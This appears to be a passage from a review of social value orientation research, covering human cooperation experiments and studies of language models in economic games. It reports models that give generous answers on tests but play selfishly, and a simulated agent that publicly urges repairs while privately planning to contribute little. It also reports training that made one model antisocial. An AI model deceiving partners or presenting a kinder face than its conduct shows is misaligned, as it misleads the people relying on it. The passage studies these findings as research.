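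Saponara and colleagues also found no relationship between a model's average score and how far it went in the Centipede Game when it played without further instructions. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game, while Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 9B and GPT-5.4 Nano took at almost every step. Most models played much the same way with either ending, unlike the human players. With only eight models, however, a correlation would have to be about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. Orientation predicts human cooperation with a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3, which would have been too small to detect here.

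### Generous answers, selfish play

A larger experiment provides better evidence that test answers do not carry over. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.8 27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. They gave each model 15 sets of choices, some based on the Slider Measure, and had it play each of three social dilemmas in 500 scenarios. In one dilemma, every token a player contributes returns less than a token to that player but benefits the partner enough to raise their combined payoff.

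They then worked out which preferences best explained the choices, allowing for mistakes, short-sighted planning and a habit of repeating the last move. Their formula includes weights for equality and for effects on the environment, and values the players' money as

(1 − θ) × own payoff + θ × partner's payoff

A θ of 0 corresponds to a preference angle of 0°, and a θ of 0.5 to 45°. With no instructions about what to value, all three models looked prosocial in the tests, with a θ of about 0.5, but individualistic in all three games, with a θ close to 0.

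Distrust probably does not explain the gap, because the partner was a simple program and the prompt disclosed the rule it followed. Planning for future rounds does not explain it either, because even in the last round the models earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse Glimmer and Qwen in the game with contributions.

Estimates from one game did help to predict play in the others, so the models were more consistent between games than between tests and games. Perhaps a choice between two columns of numbers resembles a test of generosity, which the models have been trained to answer in a socially acceptable way, while a game resembles a competition. Abels and colleagues did not test this explanation. Observing a model in one dilemma seems to predict its behavior in another better than a test does.

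### Assigning human scores

To assign orientations, Saponara and colleagues took the 56 different sets of Slider answers the human players had given. They showed each model one set at a time as its own past choices, with the resulting score and a label such as "prosocial", and told it to act accordingly. (In the unblinded version, the choices belonged to the participant whose play the model had to predict.) They then averaged the model's play over all 56 sets, giving more weight to the more common ones.

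The researchers measured error as the gap between the model's and the human players' chances of taking, averaged over the six steps. Assigning orientations reduced the average error from 0.32 to 0.24 in the zero-end game and from 0.46 to 0.28 in the fair-end game. The average of each model's percentage reduction was 25% in the zero-end game and 36% in the fair-end game.

Higher assigned scores generally made the models less likely to stop. The next table compares two scores that were common among the human players, 8° (individualistic) and 37° (prosocial), using curves the researchers fitted to all eight models together.

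| Step | Zero-end, 8° | Zero-end, 37° | Fair-end, 8° | Fair-end, 37° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 55% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 74% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 64% | 58% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 85% | 76% | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

The last row shows that at step 6 of the zero-end game, a higher score makes taking slightly more likely. This fits the theory well, because passing at that step would leave both players with nothing. The models were therefore doing more than associating "prosocial" with "pass".

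But they may exaggerate the effect of orientation. By a rough calculation from the table, two players at 37° would end the game about one step later on average than two at 8°. Human pairs with two prosocial members stopped only half a step later than pairs with none.

The improvement in fit is also less impressive when compared with simple baselines. In the zero-end game, only Qwen 3.5 27B and GPT-5.4 Mini match the human data better than an agent that flips a coin at every step. People's chance of taking rose from low to high during that game, so a constant 50% is never very far off. In the fair-end game, five of the eight models beat the coin, but that is easier because people took only about 20% of the time. An agent with no notion of orientation and a constant 20% chance of taking would probably beat most of the models there.

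Averaging could also account for some of the gain. By default, many of the models took or passed almost every time, while the human averages lay in between. If a model passes for some profiles and takes for others, its average moves towards the middle, and so towards the human average, even if it makes the wrong choices for those profiles. Saponara and colleagues compared group averages, so their comparison doesn't rule this out. Researchers could test it by checking whether a model given one person's Slider answers predicts how that person played.

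A model can closely match human play without understanding the game. Human participants had to pass a comprehension test to take part. Five of the eight models passed this test more than 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen 3.5 9B passed less than 23% of the time. The first two nearly always failed a question about how many points B gets if A takes at step 3. Yet GPT-5.4 Mini with assigned orientations produced the best match to human play in the fair-end game.

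All these results describe a model's immediate, one-token choices, which Buchanan and Foster compare to a person's quick, intuitive judgements. A model that works through the payoffs first might understand the game better and might also play more selfishly or more generously.

### Orientations in longer games

In the game *Port of Mars*, five settlers on Mars compete for points while maintaining their shared infrastructure. If the infrastructure fails, everyone loses. In each round, players divide their time between repairing the infrastructure and collecting resources that earn points. They can also play "dirty cards", which earn points but damage the infrastructure. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash play all five settlers over nine rounds.

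The researchers described SVO in the prompt and assigned the players angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°. The player at −15° spent about 3 blocks of time per round on repairs, used 60% of its opportunities to play dirty cards and finished with 10 points on average. The player at 60° spent 7 blocks on repairs, used 20% of its opportunities and finished with 4 points. The settlement survived in 81% of games, and in 71% when the players could not talk.

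The angles changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction, but there is only partial evidence that people would behave the same way. Slumbers and colleagues compared the model with human players only for four cultural types, such as people who value hierarchy and personal achievement. The model correctly ranked the types by how often they played dirty cards. But its two community-minded types spent about twice as much on repairs as its two individualistic types, while the human groups did not differ significantly. As in the Centipede Game, the model seems to have exaggerated differences between kinds of people.

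Newer models also follow assigned orientations in a game about a shared resource that regrows after each harvest. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) assigned an angle only to the group's leader, which proposed a harvesting policy. The table shows how much the leader harvested in each cycle and how many of ten runs lasted all six cycles.

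| Leader's type | Harvest, GPT-4o (8 agents) | Runs that lasted | Harvest, GPT-4.1 (20 agents) | Runs that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 3.0 | 8 | 0.6 | 7 |
| Prosocial | 4.9 | 9 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Individualistic | 9.1 | 4 | 15.8 | 1 |
| Competitive | 34.7 | 0 | 23.2 | 1 |

Each of the eight agents could take about 6 units per cycle without depleting the resource. Only the altruistic and prosocial leaders stayed within that limit. None of the groups without a leader lasted.

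In *Port of Mars*, by contrast, the settlement survived less often when the leader had a high angle. The other players had their own orientations, and a selfish leader could gain by urging them to contribute to repairs. In one game, the player at −15° told the others that "the Port's health comes first", then privately planned to contribute as little as possible. An assigned orientation may reliably change one agent's behavior but affect groups differently.

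Both studies also use the Slider Measure's boundaries to label the angles they assign, but those boundaries apply to scores, not preference angles. An agent at 60° therefore counts as altruistic, although a preference angle of 60° is closer to the prosocial 45° than to the altruistic 90°. A designer who wants an altruistic agent would do better to describe one in words or use 90°.

Some researchers infer orientation from what models write while reasoning. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) sorted agents' reasoning into SVO types in games where some agents had power over others. Subordinate agents reasoned more prosocially than leaders in the same game, although both were the same kind of model. One passage classed as prosocial recommends harvesting nothing so that the shared pool can recover fully for everyone. A patient individualist could recommend the same thing to get larger harvests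 later, so such labels need checking against choices where the agent's interests conflict with the group's.

More detailed instructions also work fairly well. Abels and colleagues described 24 combinations of priorities to their three models in ordinary language. The models' average θ in the games was 0.05 when they were told to care only about their own money and 0.93 when they were told to care only about their partner's. Intermediate priorities produced less distinct results, and some instructions worked in one game but not in another. Models told to care only about the environment gave it nearly all the weight in one game (0.99) but less than half in a game about a shared resource (0.42).

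### Changing the model itself

A prompt leaves the model unchanged, and another instruction can override it. Training can install a preference more permanently. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its later choices matched the targets closely. They did not try this with SVO, but the same method could in principle train a model towards a chosen preference angle.

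Training may change more than the weight a model gives to others' outcomes. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a model that chose antisocial allocations 5% of the time before it was trained to be antisocial and 68% of the time after. Its trust in people also fell from 4.0 to 1.7 on a five-point scale, and its trust in AI users fell from 3.7 to 1.0. Researchers treat preferences and expectations as separate causes of cooperation in people. The training changed both in this model, so a drop in its cooperation could come from either.

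Researchers can also steer a model while it is running. They find a pattern in its internal activity that distinguishes generous answers from selfish ones, then strengthen or reverse it. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a pattern found using the dictator game also affected the model's behavior in other games. In a trust game, strengthening the pattern raised the share of its money that the model invested from 16% to 43%, while reversing it lowered the share to 3%. Answers to three numerical puzzles hardly changed, which suggests that the steering did more than make all numbers larger.

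In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), strengthening a model's altruistic pattern made it share more, but suppressing the pattern to make the model more selfish had weak and erratic effects. Very strong steering in either direction made the model give reasons that did not match its choices and occasionally switch between English and Chinese. Most of these tests involve dividing money, but *MetaSteer* (2026) steers agents towards prosocial, proself or antisocial behaviour in 1,210 social scenarios where each choice changes what happens next.

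### Running a sound test

A researcher who wants to measure a model's orientation could proceed as follows.

1. Decide whose orientation is in question. A model can choose for itself, predict a typical person or act for a user, and these are separate measurements. Record the exact version of the model and whether reasoning is on, and test it with the setting it will have in use.

2. Check that the model understands the task. Ask how many points each person would get from a particular option, and report models that fail separately. For a game, ask about the consequences of several moves, as Saponara and colleagues did.

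3. Present every item in both directions, and vary the labels on the options. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) found that shuffling reduced the effect of order in a card game but did not remove it. Averaging can also hide the problem. Over both directions combined, a model that always picks the first option gets the same barely prosocial 22.6° as one that marks every midpoint. Report how often the model picks the same allocation when the order changes, as well as the average score.

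4. Reword the task several times, and change the amounts as well. The original Slider items have been public since 2011, so a model may have seen them in training along with an explanation of what they measure. New amounts need a new centre in the scoring formula.

5. Sample repeatedly, or read the token probabilities if they are available. Repeating one prompt a thousand times shows how much the answers to that prompt vary, and says nothing about other wordings. The spread between wordings is usually the better guide to how far to trust the score.

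6. Write down what the score implies for a separate game, then have the model play it. Telling the model how its partner will behave, as Abels and colleagues did, prevents distrust from being mistaken for selfishness. Choose a game in which a selfish player and a prosocial one would act differently.

7. Compare the results with simple alternatives, such as a coin flip or an agent that cooperates at a constant rate. When assigning orientations, run a version with the scores shuffled between profiles, and another that gives past choices without a label such as "prosocial". If the shuffled version fits human play equally well, the assigned scores have contributed only variety.

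## Testing for what cooperation needs besides preferences

A preference for good joint outcomes does not guarantee cooperation, and people can cooperate without one. Two selfish players will both cooperate if the fine for defecting is large enough, while two prosocial players may fail to cooperate because each misjudges what the other will do. Besides expectations, cooperation probably depends on reciprocity, norms, an ability to coordinate, and the messages, promises and incentives that surround a choice. Researchers can test for several of these by keeping the payoffs the same and changing something else. If people then behave differently, the weights they put on payoffs cannot fully explain their choices.

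### Reciprocity and intentions

In 1975, Michael Kuhlman and Alfred Marshello had prosocial, individualistic and competitive people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against programmed partners. One partner always cooperated, another always defected, and a third played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Prosocial players mostly cooperated with everyone except the constant defector. Individualistic players exploited the partner who always cooperated, but cooperated with tit-for-tat, which meets defection with defection. Competitive players defected against all three.

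These results support SVO, since the types responded differently to the same partners. But a fixed preference angle does not explain why prosocial players stopped cooperating with the constant defector. In the game (12, 8, 4, 0), someone at 45° would keep cooperating with a partner who always defects. The change could be explained by a dislike of unequal payoffs or by reciprocity, a willingness to reward kind treatment and punish unkind treatment at one's own expense.

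Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, separated these two explanations by comparing how people responded to chosen and random moves. In their game, A and B start with 12 points each. A can take up to 6 points from B or give B up to 6, and the experimenter triples any gift. B can then give points to A one for one, or spend points to punish A, who loses three for each one spent. In one version, A chose the move. In the other, the experimenter rolled dice in front of B to determine A's move, with odds that matched the choices people had made in an earlier study.

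When A chose to take 6 points, B's response reduced A's total by 8.1 points on average, compared with 1.4 when dice determined the same move. When A chose to give 6 points, B returned 6.6 on average, compared with 1.4 when dice determined the gift. 30% of B players neither rewarded nor punished any move when dice determined it, but every B player rewarded or punished at least one move when A chose.

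The formula for u implies that B should do the same thing whatever A has done. Passing a point to A is worthwhile only if B's angle is above 45°, and giving up 1 point to take 3 from A is worthwhile only if it is below −18.4°. A's earlier move affects neither threshold. Inequality aversion can explain why B responds to A's move at all, but not why B responds so much less when dice determine the move, because the gaps between their payoffs are the same in both cases. The experiment may exaggerate this difference somewhat, because B had to state a response to every possible move in advance, and Falk and colleagues acknowledge that a bad roll might make people angry only when it happens.

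Whether people accept an offer also depends on what else the proposer could have offered. In the ultimatum games that Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher report in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, responders rejected an offer of 2 points out of 10 in 44% of cases when the proposer could have offered an equal split, but in only 9% when the alternative was to offer nothing.

People also withdraw help from someone who has been unfair, even if they would not pay to punish that person. In *Social Preferences*, Charness and Rabin (2000) let players choose between 400 each and 375 for themselves with 750 for someone else. About half made the sacrifice when the other person had made no earlier move, but only about 10% did when that person had just turned down 550 each. If choices depended only on the preference angle, anyone with an angle above 4.1° would make the sacrifice both times.

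Kindness had less effect on costly help. When the other person had turned down a split of 800 for themselves and nothing for the chooser, 38% of choosers made the sacrifice, fewer than when there had been no earlier move. Kindness did affect help that cost nothing. When players chose between 400 each and 400 for themselves with 750 for the other person, 31% denied the other person the extra money if there had been no earlier move, but only 6% did after a kind one.

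A defender of SVO can reply that reciprocity is a change in orientation. Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy (2013) defined and measured it this way in *Reciprocity as an individual difference*. They gave 148 people the Slider Measure with an unknown recipient, then repeated it with four recipients who had each earlier chosen one of the allocations 85/15, 100/50, 85/85 and 50/100. The recipients had not known that anyone would see their choices, so they had no strategic reason to look generous.

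| Recipient's earlier choice | Average score towards them | Scores below own baseline | Scores above own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown (baseline) | 21.1° | – | – |
| Competitive | 12.4° | 60% | 24% |
| Individualistic | 17.7° | 48% | 30% |
| Prosocial | 28.7° | 15% | 69% |
| Altruistic | 28.5° | 16% | 66% |

Some of the individual shifts are probably noise. Scores fell most for people with high baselines and rose most for people with low ones, as they would if the baselines were partly due to chance. But noise does not explain why the average score fell for selfish recipients and rose for generous ones.

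A wish to equalise the final payoffs does not explain these choices either. Someone with that aim would respond competitively to a competitive person, but only one of the 38 people who had favoured equality did so. Their most common score was −7.82°, which comes from keeping as much as possible and giving the other person as little as possible whenever that doesn't change one's own payoff.

This reply also fits the other experiments. People learn nothing about what A is like from a roll of the dice, and offering 2 points out of 10 looks kinder when the alternative was to offer nothing. But it means that the usual test, with a stranger, gives only a starting point. Predicting cooperation then requires knowing how far each person's score moves in response to others, and about a tenth of people in the study did not react at all. If researchers instead infer a new angle from each reaction, the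 angle only redescribes what the person did.

### Norms and descriptions

A driver who slows at a junction out of habit is following a rule and may not be thinking about the other car. In *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016), the economists Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov isolated rule-following by having participants move a figure across a screen past a series of traffic lights, with instructions to wait for green. Waiting cost them money and helped no other participant, so anyone who cared only about payoffs should have ignored the lights. Many people waited, and those who waited longer tended to behave more prosocially in games with others.

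People who wait at an imaginary traffic light may only want to please the experimenter, which could also affect how they play the games, but it could affect their choices on the Slider Measure too. Someone who believes that decent people split money evenly may choose 85/85 without caring what the stranger gets, and will receive the same score as someone who does care. The two will behave differently when the norm changes and the payoffs stay the same.

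Changing how a choice is described can change which norm seems to apply. For example, people may treat the same transfer of money differently if the instructions call it stealing instead of giving. Valerio Capraro, Joseph Halpern and Matjaž Perc reviewed such effects in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2024) and argued that models of behaviour need preferences that depend on language as well as outcomes.

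In *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) gave 81 people, mostly students, four short stories in which the participant and a partner each choose how much money both receive. The stories were about collecting for charity, collecting for a campaign against genetically modified crops, entering a prize draw and playing online poker. Each person's earnings were the amount they chose for themselves plus the amount their partner chose for them. For each story, the table shows two of the five options, with the chooser's payoff first, and the preference angle above which the cooperative option is better than the selfish one.

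| Story | Cooperative option | Selfish option | Threshold | Chose cooperative | Chose selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | £5, £6 | £6, £4 | 26.6° | 59% | 35% |
| Campaign | £4, £6 | £6, £3 | 33.7° | 49% | 36% |
| Prize draw | £5, £6 | £6, £2 | 14.0° | 23% | 54% |
| Poker | £4, £5 | £5, £2 | 18.4° | 22% | 59% |

The formula for u predicts that the same people would cooperate more in the gambling stories, where giving up £1 helps the partner most, but they cooperated less than half as often. Concern for equality would also favour cooperation there, because the cooperative option narrows the payoff gap by more in those stories.

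One good reply is that the partner was a best friend in the charity story and a neighbour in the prize draw, and people may care more about a friend. Another is that the charity story gives even a selfish person a reason to want the largest total, since both people are collecting for the same cause. In both cases, people's orientation would stay the same while their idea of the outcome changed. But participants were told that the stories were only there to explain the payoffs and that they would keep the money themselves. If the outcome includes whatever a story brings to mind, researchers can't calculate u from the payoffs without also knowing how each person understood the situation.

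### Coordination

Suppose two people each choose High or Low without talking. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Colman and colleagues give the example of a footballer who can pass left or right to a teammate, who must decide which way to run. They are more likely to score on the left, but they can't score if they go different ways.

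Nearly everyone chooses High in such a game, but concern for the other player does not explain why. The players always receive the same payoff, so the formula for u multiplies every payoff by the same number, cos φ + sin φ. At 45°, payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 become 2.8, 1.4 and 0. Both choosing High and both choosing Low are still stable, as they are for two selfish players. A player does better with High if the other is more than one-third likely to choose it, whether the angle is 0° or 45°. A preference for equality makes no difference either, because no outcome favors either player.

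In *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, Duijf (2021) proves that this problem affects all the usual SVO formulas, including those with extra terms for inequality. Any formula that makes it stable for both players to choose High also makes it stable for both to choose Low. He finds that a standard model of reciprocity has the same weakness. When both players choose Low, each has done the best they could for the other, given what the other chose, so neither has any unkindness to punish.

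Philosophers and economists have proposed that people solve such problems by team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", works out the best combination of choices for the group, and does her part in it. In this game, the best combination is for both players to choose High. In the economist Michael Bacharach's version, whether a team reasoner does her part also depends on how likely she thinks the others are to reason the same way.

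People may choose High for a simpler reason. Someone with no idea what the other player will do might treat that player's two choices as equally likely, which makes High worth 1 on average and Low only 0.5. Colman and colleagues reject this reasoning as incoherent, because a partner who reasoned the same way would certainly choose High. That is a reasonable objection to a theory of perfectly rational players, but ordinary people may still assume the two choices are equally likely.

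A better test uses games in which team reasoning and self-interest lead to different choices. The same 81 people played five games with three options, C, D and E. In each game, the only Nash equilibrium for selfish players is for both to choose E, but they would each earn more if both chose C.

| Game | Payoff each if both choose C | Payoff each if both choose E | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
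| 1 | £8 | £6 | 53% | 32% | 15% |
| 2 | £8 | £7 | 57% | 4% | 40% |
| 3 | £9 | £8 | 56% | 40% | 5% |
| 4 | £8 | £6 | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| 5 | £8 | £7 | 54% | 0% | 46% |

More than half chose C every time, and at least three-quarters of them expected their partner to do the same. A selfish player who expects C can always earn more with another option, so most of these people were not simply maximising their own payoff.

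They could, however, have been maximising the total, as a prosocial person might. If both players want the largest total, both choosing C is an equilibrium in all five games. In game 4, where 86% chose C, it gives the largest total whatever the partner chooses. The other choices look more like guesses about the partner. In games 1, 2 and 5, the most popular alternative to C is the option that would earn a player the most on average if the partner chose at random. By this measure, the most popular alternative in game 3 ties with C, and in game 4 C comes first.

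The experiment is therefore good evidence against pure self-interest, but it does not distinguish team reasoning from prosocial preferences combined with confidence in the partner. Giving the players an SVO test and varying whether they see themselves as a team would help. If seeing themselves as a team affected choices among players with the same score and the same expectations of their partner, team reasoning would have much stronger support.

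Colman and colleagues argue that no weighting of the players' payoffs can replace team reasoning. Duijf shows that a payoff transformation can recommend the same choices if it takes account of more than the outcome. In his formula, a player's value for an outcome is

γ × own payoff + δ × best group result that the player's own choice allows

Here γ and δ are weights. Whatever the other player does, High allows at most 2 each and Low at most 1 each. With γ = 1 and δ = 2, the values are as follows.

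| Own choice | Other's choice | Own payoff | Best group result allowed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| High | Low | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Low | High | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | Low | 1 | 1 | 3 |

High is now the better choice whether the other player chooses High (6 versus 2) or Low (4 versus 3). This is true whenever δ is larger than γ. If the group result is the sum of payoffs, the formula can also make cooperation the best choice in a prisoner's dilemma.

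But the formula gives different values to the two middle rows, even though both players get nothing in each. The player prefers the first because she has done her part in a good plan. A decomposed game cannot measure this preference because it offers only allocations, with no joint plan. Duijf also accepts that people may need team reasoning to work out what is best for the group. His formula and team reasoning may then predict the same choices and differ only in their account of how people reach them.

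His proof and the simplest version of team reasoning both require a single best plan. When several plans are equally good, such as driving on the left or on the right, people need a convention or a chance to talk.

### Communication, commitment and incentives

A 2010 meta-analysis by the psychologist Daniel Balliet found that communication greatly increased cooperation in social dilemmas, even though a selfish player can promise to cooperate and then defect. The effect size (d) was 1.01. This is the difference in average cooperation between groups with and without communication, divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

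Talking can increase cooperation by changing what players expect each other to do. In an assurance game, a believable promise may be enough to make a doubtful player cooperate. People may also keep promises because they think they should, which is a concern about how an outcome came about. A binding commitment requires neither trust nor concern for others. Suppose two selfish players in the game (12, 8, 4, 0) can sign a contract to cooperate that takes effect only if both sign. Each gets 8 with the contract and 4 without it, so both sign.

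Incentives can also make selfish people cooperate. In the same game, a fine of 5 for defecting leaves a defector with 7 against a cooperator and −1 against another defector. Cooperating earns 8 and 0, so it is now better in both cases. In *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange combined 187 results and found effect sizes of 0.51 for rewards and 0.70 for punishments, a difference that could be due to chance. Punishment worked better when people stayed in the same group than when they changed groups or played only once.

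Incentives also worked better when they cost something to administer. Balliet and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that people who pay to reward or punish others show that they care about the group. But the formula for u does not explain why a prosocial person would pay to punish anyone. Punishment lowers both people's payoffs, so it reduces u at every angle from 0° to 90°, unless the punisher expects better behaviour later to offset this loss. Cooperation may therefore also depend on reciprocity or norms when group members have to punish one another.

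The effect of punishment varied widely. In one series of studies using similar games in different countries, it ranged from −0.16 in a Greek sample to 2.14 in an Australian one. Incentives can reduce cooperation, for instance by making an ethical decision seem like a business decision. Cooperation may also decline once the incentive is gone.

Comparing these figures with the ones for SVO does not reliably show which matters more for cooperation. The correlation of 0.28 between SVO and behaviour in social dilemmas corresponds to a d of about 0.58 between two groups of equal size, which is slightly larger than the effect of rewards and much smaller than that of communication. But an intervention's effect depends partly on how strong researchers make it. A larger fine, for example, will often have a larger effect. The effect of a trait such as SVO depends on how much the people in the sample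 differ. If everyone had a preference angle of 45°, SVO could not predict who cooperates, even if nobody would cooperate without that preference.

The effect of each kind of cause can also depend on the other. Suppose half the players in a game are prosocial and cooperate only if they can talk first, while the other half never cooperate. Talking then raises overall cooperation from 0% to 50%. The cooperation rate of prosocial players is 100 percentage points higher than that of the others if players can talk, and the same if they can't. Cooperation in this game requires both talking and a prosocial orientation, so the question of which matters more has no general answer.

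### SVO as one cause among several

The main proponents of SVO have not claimed that it explains cooperation by itself, so most of these findings don't contradict them. Pruitt and Kimmel's hypothesis already required people to expect cooperation as well as want it. Kelley and Thibaut's interdependence theory combines the structure of a situation with people's motives. Van Lange also co-wrote the meta-analysis on incentives, which uses interdependence theory to predict that incentives will work because self-interest is a powerful motive.

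A defender can also add terms to the formula for u: a penalty for inequality, a weight that changes with the other person's behaviour, a bonus for following norms and Duijf's term for taking part in a good plan. Together, these would cover nearly all the results above, but a six-question test cannot estimate so many numbers. The value of an outcome would also depend on who caused it and what else they could have done, so choices between plain allocations would no longer reveal that value. With enough terms, the formula could fit almost any behaviour after the fact, so researchers would need to check it against new choices.

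For most purposes, it is better to use SVO only to describe the weights people put on outcomes and to measure other causes of cooperation separately. This makes it easier to work out why cooperation fails. Two people who cannot agree on a plan need a way to communicate, and making them care more about each other may not help. Someone who understands the plan but prefers to exploit it needs different preferences or a different incentive.

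### Tests for a person or a machine

The tests below would show whether a person or machine with a prosocial score also cooperates. They are especially useful for language models, some of which have given prosocial answers to SVO tests and then played selfishly. Each test needs several rounds with different amounts.

1. Tell the player that their partner is certain to cooperate in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, such as (12, 8, 4, 0). Distrust is no reason to defect here, so a player who takes the 12 puts little weight on the partner's payoff. Then repeat the test with a partner who is certain to defect, to see whether the player's cooperation is conditional.

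2. Offer the choice from Charness and Rabin between 400 each and 375 for the player with 750 for the other person. Present it with no earlier move, after the other person has turned down 550 each, and after dice have ruled out the equal split. A player who responds to intentions will help less when the other person made the decision than when the dice did.

3. Describe the same payoffs as a charity collection and as a prize draw, with the same partner and a clear statement of who keeps the money. If the player cooperates only in the charity version, their good behaviour may not carry over to situations with weaker norms.

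4. Have two players choose High or Low without talking. Then give them two equally good options and let one player send a message. Shuffle the order and labels of the options separately for each player, because two copies of a model that always picks the first option could otherwise coordinate without any reasoning. Pair the model with people and with different models as well.

5. Let the players promise to cooperate, then privately offer one of them a larger reward for defecting. In a separate game, fine players for defecting over several rounds and then remove the fine. If they stop cooperating as soon as it is gone, the fine was probably the main reason they cooperated.
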